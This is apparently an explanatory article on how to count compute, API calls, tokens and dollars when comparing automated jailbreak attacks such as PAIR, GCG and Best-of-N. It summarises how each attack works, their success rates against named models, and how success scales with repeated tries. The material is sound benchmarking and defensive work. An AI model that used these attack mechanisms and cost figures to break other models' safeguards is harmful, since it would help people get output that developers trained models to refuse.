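# Reporting compute, API spend and runtime when comparing automated jailbreak attacks

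## What an automated jailbreak attack spends, and the units used to count it

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes it in its glossary as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's own user and works through ordinary queries rather than text planted in a document that the model later reads. In an automated attack, a program writes the inputs, sends them and checks the answers, sometimes hundreds of times for a single harmful request. Researchers build these programs to test how well safety training holds. They usually compare attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys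 and found that 20 rated attacks by ASR alone. An attack that needs five tries per request can have the same ASR as one that needs five thousand.

Up to three models take part. The target model is the one under attack. Some attacks also use an attacker model, a second language model that writes or revises the prompts. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, decides whether a response counts as a success. For a test set of n requests, let s be 1 for a request if the judge accepts at least one of the target's responses to it, and 0 otherwise. Then

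ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Xu and colleagues define ASR as the share of attempts that succeed, rather than the share of requests. The difference can be large. An attack that tries each request 100 times and succeeds once on each scores 1% per attempt and 100% per request.

The judge may both steer the attack while it runs and score the result afterwards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, allow for a different judge in each job. The distinction affects compute and API spend because a steering judge has to run after every attempt, whereas a scoring judge may need to run only once per request.

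### Four families by what they consume

Grouping attacks by the resources they use is coarser than Xu and colleagues' seven types, which are based on mechanism, but more helpful for comparing costs. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks, which use only the target's inputs and outputs, into fixed templates, repeated sampling and attacks driven by an attacker model. White-box attacks, which need the target's weights or gradients, are a fourth group.

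Gradient search is a white-box attack in which the attacker runs a copy of the target and uses its internal gradients to choose changes to the prompt. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which each step took one backward pass through the target and more than a hundred forward passes to try out candidate changes. Such an attack needs no attacker model or paid access, but it uses a lot of GPU time. The paper's GCG runs took about 3 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 for a rewriting attack or a template attack.

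In rewriting attacks, the effort goes into running the attacker model. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), also from 2023, the attacker model reads the target's last answer and proposes a new prompt, so each round takes an attacker call, a target call and a judge call. The proportions of these calls vary a good deal between rewriting attacks. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), a study of reusable attack strategies, reports that in its first stage of testing PAIR made about 7 attacker-side calls per starting request and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) made about 39, although TAP made slightly fewer judge calls. ReNeLLM made about 27 rewriting calls and another 25 to a safety filter, which PAIR and TAP don't use.

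Repeated sampling sends random variations of a request until one works or the budget runs out. It doesn't use an attacker model, so Best-of-N, the standard example, spends nearly all of its budget on the target and on the judge that checks each answer.

Fixed-template attacks use the fewest resources to run. A person writes a handful of wrappers in advance, and the program tries each one once. The three template attacks in the comparison by He and colleagues used five to eight templates each, and because the target's randomness was switched off, there was nothing left to try after that. Most of the effort went into writing the templates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a count of calls doesn't include those human hours.

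### The units and who can observe them

Researchers have no agreed way of reporting what an attack uses. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that attack papers report different mixtures of query counts, runtime, prompt length and readability, which makes a fair comparison hard. Part of the reason is that an attacker can measure everything on an open model, whose weights are public, but not on a closed model reached through its provider's interface.

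| Unit | What it counts | On a closed target | On an open target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target call | One response generated by the target | Countable | Countable |
| Attacker call | One response generated by the attacker model | Countable, because the attacker runs or rents that model | Countable |
| Token | A word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes | Countable for visible text; hidden reasoning only from the provider's figures | Countable |
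| FLOPs | Total floating-point operations performed | Unknown for the target | Estimable from model size and text length |
| GPU-hour | One graphics processor occupied for one hour | Unknown for the target | Measurable |
| Wall-clock time | Time from the start to the end of a run | Measurable, but dependent on the provider's service | Measurable, but dependent on the tester's hardware |
| Dollars | Money spent | On the bill | Calculable from the price of the hardware |

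Even the simplest unit, a call to the target model, needs counting rules. Many papers call this a "query", but one request to a provider's interface can return several responses. He et al. count each independently generated response as one call, even when several arrive together, because otherwise an attack could collect ten responses and report one call. They also count refusals, blocked responses and warm-up runs.

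Unlike a count of calls, a count of tokens reflects the size of each call, which may be fifty tokens or five thousand. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of every model call in the attack and its evaluation, using one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) for all visible text. Some models also reason at length in text that the user never sees, and the count for that text relies on the provider's usage figures. *For Research Purpose Only* averages the total over benchmark requests, while *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks as runnable code, gives mean tokens per query. If "query" there means a single call, an attack that makes many short calls would have a low average per query but a high average per request.

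Leaving the judge out of a cost figure can substantially understate the total. *For Research Purpose Only* includes the judge's tokens, while Xu and colleagues' definition mentions the target and any auxiliary attack models but not the judge. In *AutoRISE* (2026), where an AI agent develops attack strategies and three judges score every sample, judging accounted for between 54% and 72% of the money spent on model calls.

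FLOPs seem to be the most fundamental unit, as Ehghaghi and colleagues argue. The choice of processor and software can change wall-clock time by orders of magnitude without changing the amount of arithmetic or the difficulty of the attack. They say that multiplying FLOPs by a factor for the hardware or the contract gives GPU-hours, energy or dollars. This works well when a single factor covers the whole attack, but less well when the attacker runs one model on a private machine and pays a provider's list price for the other. Two factors then apply, so attacks can rank differently in dollars than in FLOPs.

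Estimating FLOPs also requires the target's parameter count, which providers of closed models seldom publish. Xu and colleagues tested ten models, five of them closed, and the size of all five closed models is listed as "Not disclosed". Partly for this reason, He and colleagues use target calls as their main unit and record attacker calls separately.

Dollars are a practical unit because closed providers state their prices. They also allow success and cost to be combined in one number, as in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which combines the price of an attempt with how often attempts succeed. But when prices change, the cost of the same attack on an unchanged target changes too.

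### Work in sequence and work in parallel

Unlike the other units, wall-clock time depends on the order of the work as well as the amount. Independent calls can run at the same time, but a call that uses an earlier answer has to wait for it. Repeated sampling and fixed templates use only independent calls, so an attacker with enough access can send them all at once. A rewriting attack runs in sequence because the attacker model uses the target's response to revise the prompt for the next round. Gradient search can test the candidates within a step in parallel, but the next step can't start until the best candidate is known.

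An attack that makes more calls can still finish sooner if it runs them in parallel, as an invented example shows. Attack A, a rewriting attack, makes 20 target calls and 20 attacker calls in sequence. Attack B, a sampling attack, makes 500 independent target calls, 100 at a time. Every call takes 10 seconds, both attacks use their full allowance on one request, and judging takes no time. Attack A then takes 40 × 10 = 400 seconds. Attack B takes five batches of 10 seconds, or 50 seconds.

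Suppose that a target call uses 400 tokens, including prompt and response, that an attacker call uses 2,600 because the attacker model rereads earlier attempts, and that the judge reads 2,000 for each response. The judge's figure is realistic, since the average in the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues was between 1,800 and 2,200 tokens, while the target's responses averaged only 180 to 320.

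| Invented example | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target calls | 20 | 500 |
| Attacker calls | 20 | 0 |
| Wall-clock time | 400 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Tokens without the judge | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens with the judge | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |

Attack B is eight times as fast as attack A and needs no attacker model, but it makes 25 times as many target calls. It also uses more than three times as many tokens, or twelve times as many if the judge's input tokens are included. B would therefore look more efficient than A in a paper that reported only seconds, but less efficient in one that reported only target calls.

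These orderings can change. If the provider allowed only ten calls at a time, B would need 50 batches and 500 seconds, and A would be faster. If A's attacker model reprocessed a longer history, at 12,000 tokens a call, A would use 248,000 tokens before judging, and B would use fewer. Something like this second case occurs in practice. On one small open model, Xu and colleagues measured about two and a half times as many tokens for PAIR as for Best-of-N, though PAIR still finished slightly sooner.

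Running samples in parallel can use more target calls when an attack uses early stopping, meaning it ends at the first success. Suppose the third of B's samples would have worked. Sent one by one, the samples would have used three target calls and taken 30 seconds. Sent in a batch of 100, they use 100 calls and take 10 seconds. The batch saves 20 seconds but uses 97 more calls, which is worthwhile only if calls are cheap and nobody is monitoring them.

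### Why defenders count the attacker's work

Security specialists measured defences by the effort needed to defeat them long before language models existed, and they call that effort the work factor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) compares it with the resources of a potential attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That might be enough protection against an attacker who must type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through them all in under half a second. To judge the protection, a defender therefore needs to know how fast the attacker can guess as well as how many passwords are possible.

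Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. In their view, making an attack cost more than its result is worth can be enough, so a defender need not aim for perfect resistance.

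Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor among principles that fit computer systems only imperfectly, because intruders often got in by finding a mistake rather than trying every possibility, and nobody could reliably estimate how long finding one would take. The same doubts apply to jailbreaks, which are much closer to finding a mistake than to guessing a password. There is no complete list of prompts to exhaust, so a measurement gives only the least work that any attack tried so far has needed. This is an upper bound on the work factor, and a better attack can suddenly lower it. Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, reports that most analysts had come to accept the work factor, but adds that figures for different kinds of weakness "often defy direct comparison". GPU-hours spent on an open model and calls made to a closed one are a modern example.

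The unit a defender should watch depends on what the defender controls. The provider of a closed model sees target calls and can act on them. As He and colleagues point out, commercial providers set quotas and rate limits, and repeated harmful queries can lead to warnings or account suspension. In the invented example, the provider has 500 chances to notice attack B and only 20 to notice attack A, regardless of how many tokens or how much time each attack uses. Once an open model's weights are public, its developer can't see these calls and has no account to suspend, so only the attacker's own resources limit how long the search can continue.

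## Counting queries when PAIR was compared with GCG

PAIR and GCG both appeared in 2023, and researchers have compared them by number of queries ever since, although a query involves quite different work in each. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a search that runs on open models. A few months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, which often needed fewer than twenty queries per jailbreak, and described it as orders of magnitude more efficient than existing attacks.

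GCG's count comes from its search loop, in which the program runs the model once on each candidate change to the prompt. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates in each, which makes

500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations.

PAIR runs up to 30 separate conversations with the target, each with at most three rounds, so it can send at most 90 queries for one request. It usually stops well before that.

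The PAIR paper also compares time, memory and money. The figures below come from its 2024 revision. The attacker was Mixtral, the target was Vicuna (an open model with 13 billion parameters), and the test set was the 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024).

| | PAIR | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most queries per request | 90 | 256,000 |
| ASR on Vicuna | 88% | 56% |
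| Running time | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Memory | 366 MB on an ordinary processor | 72 GB on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor |
| Money | $0.026 in provider's charges | Not given |

PAIR's successful attacks used 10 queries on average. GCG made 25,600 times that many queries but took only about 190 times as long.

### What one query involved

Dividing time by queries gives about 0.025 seconds per GCG query and 3.4 seconds per PAIR query. These figures are rough because PAIR's time includes its other models and some of its calls can run in parallel, but these complications don't explain a more than hundredfold difference.

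A GCG query is a single forward pass, in which the model reads a short text once. The attack uses only the probability that the model would begin its answer in a compliant way, so the model writes nothing. A PAIR query produces a complete answer. Language models write one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, so an answer of 150 tokens (the default length in JailbreakBench) takes about 150 passes. Ten such answers take about 1,500 passes, so counting passes instead of queries lowers the ratio between the two attacks from 25,600 to about 170. Passes also differ in size, since reading a whole prompt takes more arithmetic than adding one token to a text the model has already processed.

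If a query means a generated response, as "target call" does here, GCG uses fewer queries than PAIR. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran versions of both attacks on three small open models. For each request, their GCG searched through 250 × 512 = 128,000 candidates and then collected one response from the target, while their PAIR collected up to nine.

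PAIR's count also leaves out the attacker call and the judge call that go with each target call, so ten queries mean about thirty model calls. GCG has no attacker model, but its count of 256,000 leaves out 500 gradient computations, one for each step.

The choice of attacker model changes the count too. PAIR needed 10 queries per success with Mixtral as the attacker, 20 with Vicuna, and 28.6 with GPT-3.5, which also succeeded less often. The PAIR paper suggests that someone with little computing power might still prefer Vicuna, because it is much smaller than Mixtral. That person would report twice as many queries, even though the attack might use less compute.

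The memory figures for PAIR and GCG describe different machines. PAIR's 366 MB is the memory of the computer that sends the requests, while the models run on a provider's servers. The PAIR paper lists Mixtral at 56 billion parameters, and at two bytes per parameter its weights alone would fill about 112 GB, more than GCG's 72 GB.

The two counts also use different stopping rules. PAIR's 10 is an average over runs that ended on success, whereas GCG's 256,000 is the full allowance for a run. JailbreakBench reports the same GCG count for Vicuna, where the attack succeeded on 80% of requests, as for Llama-2, where it succeeded on 3%. Some of those evaluations may have achieved nothing. Zou and colleagues found that later steps could even lower the success rate of the resulting prompts on another model.

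### Searching on one model and attacking another

Trying strings found on one model against another makes GCG's queries even harder to count. In their best-known experiment, Zou and colleagues searched for strings on open models, then tried the finished strings on closed ones. They ran three searches over the same 25 training requests. Two of the searches used two open models each, and the third used four. They then tried up to four strings on each of 388 other requests. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4.

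The provider of GPT-4 therefore received at most four prompts per request. Behind them stood a search of up to

256,000 × 25 × (2 + 2 + 4) = 51.2 million forward passes,

because each candidate had to run on the training requests and on every model in the search. This is an upper limit, since the program brought in the training requests gradually. Shared among 388 requests, it comes to about 132,000 passes each, and the share falls further whenever the attacker reuses the strings. Both 4 and 132,000 are defensible answers to the question of how many queries the attack spent per request on GPT-4. The smaller number matters to a provider watching its traffic, and the larger one to anyone estimating the attacker's computing bill.

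The smaller number also needs careful interpretation, because Zou and colleagues collected eight answers per prompt on PaLM-2, a Google model, and counted a success if any complied. Four strings could therefore produce 32 target calls.

### What JailbreakBench recorded

JailbreakBench made query and token counts part of a standard report. Its twelve authors include all six who wrote the PAIR paper. JailbreakBench criticizes existing work for, among other things, computing costs and success rates "in incomparable ways". Some of its results appear below. The third attack, random search, starts with a prompt based on a hand-tuned template and tries random changes to it.

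| Attack | Target | ASR | Average queries | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 69% | 34 | 12,000 |
| PAIR | Llama-2 | 0% | 88 | 29,000 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 34% | 51 | 13,000 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 80% | 256,000 | 17 million |
| GCG | Llama-2 | 3% | 256,000 | 17 million |
| GCG | GPT-4 | 4% | Not given | Not given |
| Random search | Vicuna | 89% | 2 | 3,000 |
| Random search | GPT-4 | 78% | 1,000 | 515,000 |

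The token column improved the comparison. On Vicuna, GCG made about 7,500 times as many queries as PAIR but used about 1,400 times as many tokens, because its average query had 66 tokens and PAIR's had about 350. A token count still combines input tokens with output tokens, which take longer to process. Chao and colleagues print a sample record of one PAIR run in which slightly more than half of the tokens were the target's output, while GCG's search processes almost entirely input tokens.

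The sample record in JailbreakBench stores two query counts. The run made 30 queries, and the fifth produced the jailbreak. A report of 5 queries shows when the attack succeeded but leaves out the other 25 queries the attacker made. The record has no field for attacker calls or judge calls.

Chao and colleagues gave no query counts for hand-written prompts or for strings found on another model, since it was "unclear how to count them", so GCG has no count on GPT-4. For random search, they counted the queries made during the attack but not those used to prepare its template and starting point. They acknowledge the omission and credit this preparation for the attack's low query counts. The 2 queries listed for Vicuna are therefore the number needed for one more request after this one-off preparation.

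JailbreakBench also averages differently from the PAIR paper, which gives queries per success and leaves failed requests out. The 88 queries on Llama-2 must include failures, because with an ASR of 0% there were no successes to average. (The figure is slightly below the cap of 90, perhaps because PAIR's own judge ended a few runs on answers that the benchmark's judge later rejected.)

Let n be the number of requests and k the number of successes, and let S and F be the queries spent on successful and failed requests. Researchers can then report any of these:

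- S / k, the average over successful requests only
- (S + F) / n, the average over all requests
- (S + F) / k, the whole expenditure per success

PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna, with an average of 10 queries per success, so S is 880. If each of the 12 failures used all 90 queries, F is 1,080, and the three averages are 10, 19.6 and 22.3.

The choice hardly matters for an attack that nearly always works, but it can matter more than anything else for one that rarely does. A picture of the JailbreakBench website in the same paper lists PAIR at 2,205 average queries on Llama-2, compared with 88 in the results table, and GCG at 12.8 million, compared with 256,000. The website's numbers are probably total queries per success, including queries from failed attempts. The PAIR paper gives success rates on Llama-2 of 4% for PAIR and 2% for GCG, and dividing the table's counts by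 these rates gives 2,200 and 12.8 million. If so, JailbreakBench set out to standardise query counts but published them under two definitions, with results that differ by a factor of 25 for PAIR and 50 for GCG.

Later papers have not agreed on a rule. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) counts GCG's optimisation steps as queries, remarking that steps are not direct queries but that "the two are still comparable". A full run of 500 steps would count as 500 queries under this rule and 256,000 in JailbreakBench. An attack that needed 1,000 queries would therefore appear to use twice as many queries as GCG in the first paper and 1/256 as many in the second.

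### Query counts in 2026

More recent papers disclose more about how they count queries, so readers can check how much a headline number depends on the counting method. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attack in which the target model also acts as the attacker. It reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak, the fewest of the seven attacks compared, while PAIR needed 35.3. The main text defines the count as calls to the target and to a small model that repairs badly formatted output. For the other attacks, the count also includes attacker calls. The count excludes calls to the three judges that check the answers.

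In an appendix they estimate the total number of calls at about 41 with one judge and about 104 with all three. The appendix also describes the 7.9 as target calls alone, which contradicts the main text, and its totals add the repair calls separately. The contradiction affects the ranking. On average 21% of responses needed repair, so adding those calls would raise 7.9 to about 9.6, above the 8.8 and 9.5 that two of the competing attacks needed.

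The estimate of 104 looks too high, however, because it counts about twelve judge calls for every target call. The appendix gets twelve by having three judges score each of four answers, but those four answers took four target calls to produce. At three judge calls per target call, the total would be about 33, or about 17 with a single judge, which is still two to four times the headline figure.

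The PAIR results from Kulshreshtha and colleagues also show how leaving failures out of the average query count can make a harder target look easier. PAIR succeeded on 49.2% of requests on GPT-5.1, with an average of 52.7 queries per success, but on only 3.7% on Claude Opus 4.5, with an average of 28.4.

A query count may miss most of the work in a white-box attack. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) presents an attack that changes a model's internal activity as the model runs. On Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the attack needed an average of 1.8 "external" queries, meaning attempts at a full answer, compared with 12.4 for an older attack called AutoDAN. The paper concedes that this count doesn't capture the computation used, and adds internal passes, FLOPs per success and seconds per success as measures.

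| Attack on Llama-3.1-70B | External queries | Internal passes | Trillion FLOPs per success | Seconds per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new attack | 1.8 | 32 | 0.53 | 6.1 |
| AutoDAN | 12.4 | 0 | 0.44 | 5.2 |

The new attack uses about one-seventh as many queries but slightly more arithmetic and time. It also runs the model internally to work out what to change, and these internal passes outnumber the external queries by about 18 to 1. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* sensibly counts each pass separately even when the hardware processes several at once, because batching saves time but not arithmetic.

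The extra columns have problems too. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion for a model of this size. The reported 0.53 trillion FLOPs would therefore cover fewer than four tokens, but the attack allows up to 128 tokens per answer and also makes 32 internal passes. The absolute figures can't be right, and this affects the paper's comparison, which used FLOPs to decide how many answers each competing attack could generate. The zero for AutoDAN is also doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues ran AutoDAN for 100 steps with 256 candidates in each, and testing 25,600 candidates takes a lot of computation whether or not a paper calls it internal. The extra columns make a comparison fair only if researchers look for hidden work in every attack, not just their own.

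### Questions to ask of a query count

Nguyen and colleagues recommend separate counts for target calls, prompt-generation calls, judge calls, candidate evaluations and gradient computations, with an allowance for the length of responses. They also want researchers to keep records of failed calls and retries. Where a paper offers a single number, a reader can ask:

- Did the model write an answer for each query, or only read a text once? How long were the texts?
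- Which model received the queries: the target itself, or a stand-in on the researchers' own machine?
- Does the number include attacker calls, judge calls, format repairs and retries, and did the researchers apply the same rule to the competing attacks?
- Is it the most the attack could spend, what it spent before stopping, or the position of the first success?
- Does the average include failed requests, and does it divide the total by requests or by successes?
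- Did the attack also compute gradients or run the model internally between queries?
- What work came before the first query, and how many requests share it?

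## Comparing one attempt with the best of many

Even when researchers count target calls in the same way, they may allow one attack far more calls than another before recording a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a case from 2023 involving Generation Exploitation, an attack proposed by Huang and colleagues. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target's output is sampled. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for it and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

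Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG ran its search for 500 steps and then collected a single response, so it had only one chance to succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own experiments that having the judge check every response, instead of just the one the scoring model chose, raised the ASR only modestly. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% is the share for which one particular response did. They liken comparing the two to a medical study that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Those figures can't show whether the new treatment is better, though it may well be.

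### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each response to a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other tries. One response then fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 392, the chance that every response fails is 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.02, so the attack succeeds about 98% of the time.

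| Chance per response | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

If all requests were equally difficult, a 0.56% chance of success per response would produce the 89% that Huang and colleagues reported.

Real requests vary in difficulty, so it is a mistake to put the average p into the formula. The three invented test sets below all have an average p of 1%. The last column gives ASR@392, where ASR@B is the ASR when an attack may make at most B target calls per request.

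| Test set of 100 requests | Average p | ASR@392 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request has p = 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Half have p = 2%, half have p = 0 | 1% | 50% |
| One has p = 100%, the rest have p = 0 | 1% | 1% |

Extra tries don't help with a request that has already succeeded or one that can never succeed. They help most when many requests have a small but nonzero chance of succeeding on each try. The average p can be the same in all these cases, and putting it into the formula gives an ASR that is too high whenever difficulty varies between requests.

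Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 responses per setting instead of eight. One of the settings was temperature, which controls how randomly each word is chosen. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every setting, but the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature. At low temperature, a request tends to succeed nearly always or nearly never, so repeating it gains little. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but lifted it for others from practically zero to slightly above. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but more requests could succeed at least once in 49 tries.

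This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable. A user who asked once would have noticed little difference except at the highest temperatures.

### Resampling as a baseline

If repetition alone raises the ASR, an attack that uses many tries should have to beat the same number of tries with the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on 160 requests from a large comparison by Chu and colleagues. That comparison had given 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, the single try had succeeded for 31% of requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, at least one try succeeded for 83% of them.

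The best attack in the original comparison reached 88% (± 4 points), and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues do not directly compare 83% with 88% because they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses, but even a small difference could account for the five-point gap. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the more elaborate attacks added much.

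It is weaker evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 is, because many of the 160 requests, such as those for ordinary information about dating apps, were not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, clearly not in two, and arguably in the other seven. There is little reason for a model to refuse such requests, which makes it easier for plain resampling to score well.

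### Best-of-N makes the number of tries visible

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) plotted attack success rate (ASR) against the number of tries instead of reporting a single ASR. They tried up to N random variations of each of 159 requests, with N as high as 10,000 for text. Asking once, without variation, succeeded on 0.6% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

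The table gives their success rates and the reported cost of a run, including the judge, for four models of the time.

| Target | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49%, $9 | 74%, $87 | 89%, $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41%, $14 | 63%, $135 | 78%, $1,352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66%, $13 | 85%, $131 | 92%, $1,311 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11%, $34 | 30%, $343 | 50%, $3,428 |

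Early tries raise the attack success rate far more per dollar than later ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 50 tries to 100 added almost 8 percentage points for about $7, while going from 7,200 to 10,000 added little more than 1 point for $379. The dollar figures rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of tries, as they would if every request used all of its tries. But the attack stops at the first success, so the figures probably overstate the cost of the larger runs.

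An attack counts as a success in this table if it obtained one harmful response, which is a weaker result than finding a prompt that works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again, only about 30% of the new responses were harmful. This low reliability matters to someone who wants to share the prompt with others, but not to someone who needs only one answer.

Hughes and colleagues also ran the resampling baseline. With 500 tries, random variation succeeded on between 24% and 68% of requests, depending on the model. That was 3.5 times the rate for plain resampling on two of the models and 22 times on the third, so plain resampling must have reached only about 3% to 19%. Plain resampling had reached 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat with just 50 tries. The two experiments used different targets, requests, temperatures and judges, so researchers need to measure the baseline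 in each new experiment.

### The shape of the curve

Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a regular curve,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the ASR for text at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

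If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. The same mismatch appears when language models make repeated attempts at mathematical problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains both cases as the result of averaging over requests of different difficulty. Easy requests succeed early and drop out, leaving harder ones, so the overall curve flattens. Difficulty seems to depend partly on the request itself. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each one needed, the rankings for different models usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

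### Forecasting large N from small samples

Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the result from far fewer tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER for this purpose. SABER gives each request its own p and assumes that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives, for large N,

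ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on N. (In full, C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.) A low α means that many requests have a p very close to zero, so success grows slowly as tries are added. Feng and colleagues put this the wrong way round at one point in their text, but their formulas are clear.

The version that usually worked best starts from the measured success rate after n tries:

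ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α.

As an invented example, suppose that an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries and fails on the other 40%, and that α is 0.4. Ten times as many tries multiplies the failure rate by 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.4, which reduces it to 16%, so the forecast success rate for 1,000 tries is 84%.

A simpler method would put each request's observed success rate directly into the formula for repeated attempts, but it would treat a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. A request with p = 0.2% fails 100 times in a row about 82% of the time, yet it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. SABER avoids this problem by fitting the distribution to all the requests together, which allows for requests that failed every time by chance.

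Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, predicting ASR@1000 from 100 tries per request. SABER's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simpler method. For random text variations on GPT-4.1 mini, the true ASR@1000 under one judge was 92.6%. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%. SABER can also estimate how many tries an attack needs to reach a given ASR. In one case it predicted that reaching 95% would take 466 tries, and it took 484.

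The same experiments show that the number of tries can change which attack looks best. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack using a specially trained attacker model beat random text variations on the first try. Random variations had overtaken it by the 15th try, and at 1,000 tries they led 93% to 75%.

### When a forecast can fail

SABER assumes that tries are independent and that the provider lets them continue. The first assumption suits Best-of-N but not PAIR, whose tries build on one another. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values are specific to a particular attack, target, judge and set of requests, so changing the requests may change the whole forecast.

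The curve may also depart from a power law at large N. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, fitted several statistical models to data from at most 100 tries and checked them against as many as 10,000 tries on two small open models. Under a power law, the exponent, which SABER calls α, would stay constant there. Biroli found that it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 within the first thousand. Beyond the first 100 tries, the Beta-based forecast of the share of requests not yet jailbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one target and almost 2 on the other, while Biroli's own five-parameter model was off by a factor of about 1.2. On the first target, however, the two forecasts diverged only when this share was below 0.1%. That is less than half a request in a test set of 400, so the error would barely show in the ASR.

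Because the test set is finite, almost all the remaining failures after enough tries come from the single hardest request. The failure rate then falls exponentially, as it would for that request alone. Biroli thinks this explains the exponential curves that other researchers have reported. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a different explanation, that a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success. Both explanations imply that success at large N can grow faster than SABER predicts. The power-law forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

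A forecast can also be too high. If a filter blocks certain requests every time, their p is exactly zero and the true curve levels off below 100%. A Beta distribution can't represent a group of requests with p exactly zero, so SABER's forecast keeps rising toward 100%.

### False positives accumulate too

A forecast of the ASR predicts the judge's decisions, and judges can differ widely. When Biroli gave the same responses to two automated judges, one marked 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a human check on one of the targets, 14% of the responses the first judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the second flagged.

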